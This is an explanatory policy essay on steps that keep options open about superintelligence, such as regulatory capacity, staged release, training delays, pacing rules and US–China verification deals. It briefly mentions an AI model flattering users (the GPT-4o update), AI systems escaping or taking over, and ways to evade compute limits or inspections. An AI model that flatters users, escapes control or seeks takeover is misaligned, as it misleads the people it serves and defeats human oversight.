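People who disagree about whether to launch superintelligence now or in ten years can still agree on steps that leave both choices available. Three questions can help people judge such a step. Would the choice it protects disappear without it? Will people learn something in the meantime that could change their minds? Can they undo the step if it proves to be a mistake?

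A government that may want a railway in thirty years can buy a strip of land along the route today. If it waits, people will build houses there and the railway will become far more expensive. The government learns nothing from the purchase, but it will keep getting passenger numbers, and it can sell the land if they disappoint. Most steps proposed for AI do worse than this in at least one of these respects.

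### Building the capacity to act later

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI argue that governments should avoid strict rules on AI for now and spend the time learning how to regulate it well. They assume that transformative AI has a real chance of arriving within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, that a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight, and that building the institutions for this takes years. The case for preparing now depends mostly on the last assumption, because a government that could hire experts and set up secure testing in a month could safely wait until it needed them.

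Most of the proposed measures are meant to gather information. Companies would publish their safety policies and report more sensitive details privately to an agency, and auditors would check that the companies followed their own plans. These requirements need not be a heavy burden. Under a rule the Biden administration proposed, about five companies would each have had to send the government one email every few months.

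Winter and Bullock would also protect employees who warn the government about a serious danger, even if their employer has broken no law. Their example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown security flaws in software. Releasing such a model to the public without warning would probably have been legal. California's new AI law protects people who report catastrophic risks only if their job is to assess or manage those risks, so an engineer who objected might have had little protection.

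Governments also need people who understand what they receive. Bullock (2026) notes that Britain's AI Security Institute gets ten times as much funding as its American counterpart, although Britain has a much smaller economy and AI industry.

Rules written too early can fail to cover what they were meant to cover. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, later vetoed by the governor, that covered only AI models costing more than $100 million to train. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. If the bill had become law, legislators would have had to pass another bill to change the threshold. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions. They also favor if-then rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs.

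The word "radical" in their title refers to how much governments should spend. They argue that a measure with a 95% chance of being useless would still be worth its cost many times over, but that depends on the cost and on the size of the disaster it might prevent. Suppose an agency costs $1 billion a year for ten years and has a 5% chance of preventing a disaster that would cost the United States 1% of a year's output, or roughly $300 billion. The agency is worth $15 billion on average and costs $10 billion. At $2 billion a year, it would cost more than it was worth. A larger disaster would justify far more spending.

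The obvious libertarian objection is that a government with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Bullock compares this to handing agencies a hammer and hoping they don't start seeing nails. He admits he can't promise that nobody will abuse the powers, but he expects better-prepared governments to benefit AI companies as well as the public in the long run. He argues that if rapid progress led to a surge in public demand for regulation, companies might prefer a government capable of competent, targeted regulation.

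Governments might also build the capacity to act and never use it. A reader of Bullock's article remarked that deciding when to act is harder than preparing to. Governments had early warnings about leaded petrol but took half a century to start phasing it out. An excellent agency is worth about a fifth of what its designers suppose if its government would act in only one emergency out of five.

If-then rules partly answer both objections, because they commit a government to act, but only in specified circumstances. IFP, an American think tank, proposes thresholds for automated AI research. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to move computing power and staff to other work, such as spreading existing AI more widely. Somebody would still have to judge whether the company had crossed the threshold, and the company would have good reason to deny it.

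Light rules are easy to undo, sometimes too easy. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and the government abandoned the proposed reporting rule. Other rules stay in force after they stop being useful. Winter and Bullock cite a 1992 American law on home taping that personal computers made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. They warn that regulation is often harder to remove than people expect. That is also a reason to be careful about the agencies they recommend.

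An expiry date forces legislators to look at a rule again, but it doesn't guarantee a sensible decision. Congress let its 1994 ban on many semi-automatic weapons lapse after ten years, and it made most of the temporary surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act permanent. For AI, an expiry date makes most sense for rules that depend on a technical measure, such as training cost, because the measure will probably be out of date within a few years.

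### Releasing AI in stages and withdrawing it

A company can also learn about a model by releasing it to a few people first and expanding access if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a model seriously harms one user in 10,000. A trial with 1,000 users has about a 10% chance of including such a case, but a trial with 30,000 has a 95% chance. If the company notices the harm and stops there, about three people will have suffered it, compared with about 10,000 if it had released the model to 100 million people at once.

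The same trial is nearly useless against rare misuse. If the danger comes from one user in ten million who wants to build a weapon, a trial with 30,000 people has a 99.7% chance of including no such user. Staged release works for harms that are common enough to show up early and small enough to survive.

OpenAI could reverse a harmful update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it still had the old version. It released the update on 25 April, users complained that the model now praised even their bad ideas, and the company began restoring the old version three days later. By OpenAI's account, a small trial had gone well because users liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. It learned from the mistake and said it would treat similar problems as a reason to block a launch.

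Withdrawing the whole model was much harder. GPT-4o had been available for fifteen months when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users protested, including some who had come to regard the model as a friend, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. Users protested again when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, although the company said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day.

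The main objection to relying on recall is that the systems people depend on most are the hardest to withdraw. Few people depend on a three-day-old update, but a model that runs hospital records and payrolls would be far harder to recall. OpenAI's second attempt at withdrawal came six months after its first, much longer than anyone would have in an emergency. The best reply is that users can prepare. A hospital could keep a second system in use, as Collingridge recommended for technologies in general, and practise switching to it once or twice a year. This costs money every year and has no visible benefit until something goes wrong, so many hospitals would probably not do it unless a regulator required it.

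A company can also hold a model back before anyone depends on it. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei said that Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from general release between February and June 2026 and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. But a company can still use a model it hasn't released. If AI companies use their best models to build better ones, the gap between what they have and what the public knows about can widen during the delay.

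### Pauses and waiting periods

Some steps therefore apply before a model exists, or before its developer can use it for research. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the decision, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January.

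Anthropic is using the pause mainly to make its models harder to steal and to improve their alignment. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to working on safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees are following. The company has also fixed over 18,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers.

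Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated how much Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run would delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland reports a median estimate of only two to three days, although he thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic postponed one training run but did not stop its research. Its staff can still test ideas on a smaller scale and improve existing models. When the big run starts in January, it can use whatever they have discovered since November.

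Delaying a new model by six weeks can set back dangerous capabilities by only a few days. Suppose those capabilities require a fixed amount of research, and the new model would make research 6% faster. If the model arrives 42 days late, the company loses 6% of 42 days, or about two and a half days of progress. Stopping all research for the same period would lose all 42 days. The 6% is illustrative and doesn't come from the forecasters' model, but the same reasoning applies to any pause that leaves most of the work running.

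In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) see the same weakness in a broader limit on pretraining, which could end in the kind of abrupt advance that Bostrom fears after a ban on training. They also think companies could plausibly automate AI research fully by improving only the later stages of training.

Thieves who copy a model's weights can't be made to give them back, so using the six-week delay to improve security before the model exists protects a choice that Anthropic could otherwise lose for good. The delay is also easy to end. Slowing AI down by two to three days would achieve little by itself, so the delay's value depends mostly on what Anthropic does with that time.

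Anthropic's other new measure, which could have a larger effect, is an experimental 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to make future models more capable. It may still use the model for safety and security work immediately. Amodei wants a law requiring all leading companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, while Lifland reports estimates for two earlier milestones.

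| Measure | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait | – | – | 126 days later |
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later | – |

A 14-day wait can delay research by more than 14 days in total because it applies to every new model. Suppose each model makes research twice as fast as the one before. During each wait, researchers use the older model, so in 14 days they do the work they could have done in seven with the new one. After five generations, they are 35 days behind. If they had stopped work during each wait, they would be 70 days behind.

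Even a 60-day wait would add only about four months in this model, far less than the extra year or two that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risk. All the estimates assume that companies apply the wait to every AI model and that the forecasters are roughly right about how much AI speeds up its own development.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check any of this. Outsiders never saw the original date for the training run, and the company itself decides when its security is good enough and which research counts as safety work. The delay also wasn't entirely new, since Anthropic had told investors in October that it was postponing a large training run by more than a month. That disclosure is a reason to believe a run really was postponed, because a company can get into legal trouble for false statements in a prospectus, but it doesn't show that the time was well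 spent.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a similar point in September, when he told Fortune (2026) that earlier slowdowns were a good first step but that the world needed predictable, verifiable pacing across all the leading companies. Anthropic's response is to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as employees. They could check the dates, but they would depend on the company for access unless a law guaranteed it.

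Amodei also argues that one company's example can influence the others. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Zvi agrees that this happens but points out that a leading company also encourages its rivals to develop AI faster.

Pauses are also hard to time. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof argues that pausing too early uses up time when safety research is least productive and prevents people from finding out when the most dangerous period will be. The essay favors adjustable restrictions, such as a limit that rises at a controlled rate. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a restriction on training leads to a later burst of progress only if it ends suddenly and companies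 can catch up to where they would have been. Lifting a limit gradually would avoid a sudden end, provided nobody broke the limit in the meantime.

### Agreeing on a pace within one country

A company that slows down alone risks falling behind, so many people in the industry want governments to slow all companies together. The *Pacing the Frontier* letter, which AI company employees signed in July 2026, is an example of building capacity for this. The signatories asked for the "technical and governance tools" that a coordinated slowdown would need, rather than an immediate pause.

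Some signatories wanted more. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said people had to coordinate a slowdown to survive.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written about a week after the letter, sets out four ways for the government to slow American companies. It could stop progress for a while by requiring them to use all their computing power to run existing models for customers. It could require them to use 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for improving models' capabilities. It could ban the use of any model in AI research until, say, nine months after its training ended, a wait about twenty times as long as Anthropic's. Or it could limit how much risk each company may take.

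A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, because many projects do both. The AI Futures Project would therefore require companies to publish nearly everything produced with the 25%. A company that secretly used this share to improve its models would pay the full cost of work that its competitors could also use.

A limit on risk directly restricts what people care about, but nobody can measure that risk well. As an example, the AI Futures Project suggests that each company might run a 1% risk of existential catastrophe a month. If three companies did so for 18 months, the total risk would be about 42%. That is lower than the project's guess of a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover if development continues at full speed, but it is still enormous. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure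 per flight hour.

The choice between these options also affects how much power the government gains. A rule about shares of computing power applies equally to every company, whereas a rule about risk depends on judgement, so a hostile government could use it to punish a company it disliked. The AI Futures Project considers a well-run risk limit the best option in principle, but acknowledges it would be the easiest of the four to abuse.

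OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a limit based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is roughly as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Companies would agree not to train models with a perplexity below a set level until they could understand and monitor AI better. Larsen and colleagues support the idea as one part of a larger system, but show how a company could cheat. It could make a model give the letter Z no chance of appearing. The model's perplexity would then be infinite on any text containing a Z, even if the model were extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

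Congress has not yet passed a major bill on frontier AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals as they stood in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would go furthest by letting the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have separately introduced a bill to ban superintelligence.

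Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in the middle of 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that his median estimate for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. If he is right, an ordinary legislative delay of a year would make the measures too late. Under Narayanan and Kapoor's slower forecasts, legislators have time to get the details right, and a hasty law could do lasting damage.

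### Whether China would overtake a slower United States

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that China is less likely to carry on and take the lead during a US slowdown than opponents of a slowdown usually claim, because Chinese companies make part of their progress by following American ones. They train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that have already worked, and sometimes benefit from stolen secrets. The article estimates that China is six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow.

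If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would also wait longer for something to copy, so the gap might hardly change. Restrictions on computing power would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. This reasoning applies to modest slowdowns, because followers gain less from copying the leaders as the leaders move more slowly, and a lead of about a year wouldn't last through a ten-year slowdown.

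### A deal between the United States and China

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes a longer slowdown, in which a deal between the two countries postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. This "Plan A" is written as a detailed story, but it is a recommendation, not a forecast. The team puts the chance of anything like it happening at 5 to 20%. Even then, Kokotajlo thinks there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

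The two countries could check each other's computing hardware, so they would not need to trust each other. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes how. Few companies design advanced AI chips and few factories make them, so inspectors could track every new chip. The governments would find existing chips through sales records and by looking for data centres that use as much electricity as a city. They would then move the chips to registered sites, where the other country's inspectors could check what the machines were doing.

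The plan's designers estimate that this would find 98.5% of existing chips. If a country hid the other 1.5% for a secret project, a training run that would take one month on all its chips would take 67 months, or more than five and a half years, on the hidden ones. The designers think a secret project would need over a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This delay would protect a deal for some years but not indefinitely, because better methods would steadily reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needed.

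*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a stricter approach, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit how much computation anyone could use to train a model and ban research that brought superintelligence closer. People could keep using present AI systems. The research ban addresses the weakness of controlling chips alone, but inspectors would find it much harder to enforce than the limit on computation, since a few people can work out a better training method without a large data centre.

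Either deal would keep open options that a race would probably close. Both would also give researchers time to learn about more capable AI, though researchers would learn more under Plan A because it lets AI advance to the level of the best human experts before a long pause.

Ending such a deal safely is harder. Companies would go on building data centres while it lasted, so if it collapsed after several years, the two countries could race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. Kokotajlo therefore wants them to agree that if the deal breaks down, they will destroy the data centres built since it began. This is a rare attempt to plan for a treaty's failure, but a government that had just left the deal in order to race would have a strong reason to keep its data centres. The plan would probably work only if the other side could disable them.

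Dave Friedman raises a more basic difficulty in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He argues that inspections can show whether each side is keeping a bargain, but not which bargain to make. Plan A would let Chinese companies catch up, which makes it attractive to Beijing and probably unacceptable in Washington. A deal that preserved the American lead would have the opposite problem.

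Kokotajlo answers that superintelligence threatens the country that builds it in a way that nuclear weapons don't. A president can't use a nuclear arsenal to win an election, and warheads don't act on their own against the country that owns them. If American leaders came to believe this, they might prefer an enforced tie to a dangerous victory. So far, they have shown little sign of believing it. Smaller measures may be more realistic for now, such as the hotline for reporting AI incidents that the White House has taken steps to set up with China.

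### Power in the hands of the enforcers

A system that can stop a dangerous training run can also stop a competitor's or a political opponent's. The technology for checking every large data centre could help keep a regime in power for a very long time, which is the danger that *AGI and Lock-in* describes. Plan A tries to limit this danger by having no single world regulator. Each country would regulate its own companies, while the others could see what they were doing. Companies would also have to publish their research and explain what values they were giving their AI systems.

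Sharing information this way makes a secret seizure of power harder, but two governments that agreed with each other could still exclude everyone else. In Astral Codex Ten's account, other countries would get a share of the wealth and the AI, but not much of a vote.

Plan A spends a decade keeping options open, but it also ends with a step that would close one of the most important of them, perhaps permanently. Once researchers were very confident that AI systems were aligned, perhaps around 2040, governments would give those systems the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons. Human leaders would keep control of ordinary policy. The argument for this is that humans might otherwise start a nuclear war or break the deal. But the step would rest on a single judgement, and if the researchers were wrong, nobody would be able to take back control of the weapons.

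The Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin suggested a more limited power in January 2025. Large AI chips would need approval from three international bodies every week to keep running. In an emergency, withholding approval could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. The approval would cover all the chips or none, so the bodies couldn't switch off an enemy's chips and leave an ally's running. The power to switch off everything is still considerable, though, and governments would be tempted to build military chips that don't need approval.

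### Developing defences first

Slowing a dangerous technology usually requires other people's consent, while speeding up a defence against it often doesn't. Suppose a dangerous technology is ten years away and a defence against it is twelve. Delaying the danger by three years or bringing the defence forward by three would both put the defence a year ahead. But a country can pay for a defence such as vaccines without asking its rivals to stop their work, and it can share the vaccines with them.

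Nick Bostrom called this approach differential technological development in 2002. It means trying to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. It is compatible with Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, which doesn't specify the order in which technologies are developed.

In 2023 Buterin proposed a version called defensive acceleration, or d/acc. He wanted to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as air filters that remove viruses and software that programmers can prove free of certain errors. He preferred defences that don't require a powerful central authority, as when a filter in a school protects the pupils without giving anyone control over the world's laboratories. Winter and Bullock present d/acc as a way to avoid a future in which a government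 develops transformative AI in secret.

Many of these steps keep options open by making later mistakes less harmful. A society with good filters and fast vaccine production can allow more biological research than one without them, because it is more likely to contain an accident. The steps are also fairly easy to undo. A government can close a vaccine factory it turns out not to need, although it can't withdraw the knowledge of how to make the vaccine.

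The strongest objection to speeding up defensive technologies is that the same knowledge often helps attackers. An AI system that finds flaws in software lets engineers repair them and criminals exploit them. Research on how a virus spreads can improve a vaccine or a weapon. People choosing which technology to speed up may therefore choose badly and not find out until it has spread.

Giving defenders access to an AI system before attackers get a similar one is a partial solution. Suppose the system finds all the serious flaws in a set of programs, and engineers repair 5% of the remaining flaws each week. If attackers get a similar system after four weeks, about 81% of the flaws remain. If they get it after six months, 26% remain, and after a year, 7%. A temporary head start can therefore produce lasting protection, because attackers can't use a flaw that has been repaired. However, many machines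 never receive updates, so the last few per cent of flaws may take decades to disappear.

Head starts also favour whoever gets them. If a company gives its best security tools to large banks first, small hospitals may be exposed when attackers get similar tools. A government could reduce this unfairness by paying for repairs to widely used free software, because everyone would receive the repairs at the same time.

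Some dangers may have no good defence. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, better filters and safer software would not stop a superintelligence that wanted to get rid of people, because it could find a method that nobody had prepared for. Even so, stronger computer security would make it harder for weaker systems to escape or for thieves to steal them, which could give people more time.

Astral Codex Ten reports that the devices for checking AI data centres would take one or two years to develop. Kokotajlo's team expects the first ones to cost a few billion dollars and to add between 0.1 and 1% to the cost of each new data centre. A government can develop them before deciding whether it wants a deal with China. If it waits until it wants one, it may be unable to check whether China is complying for the deal's first two years.
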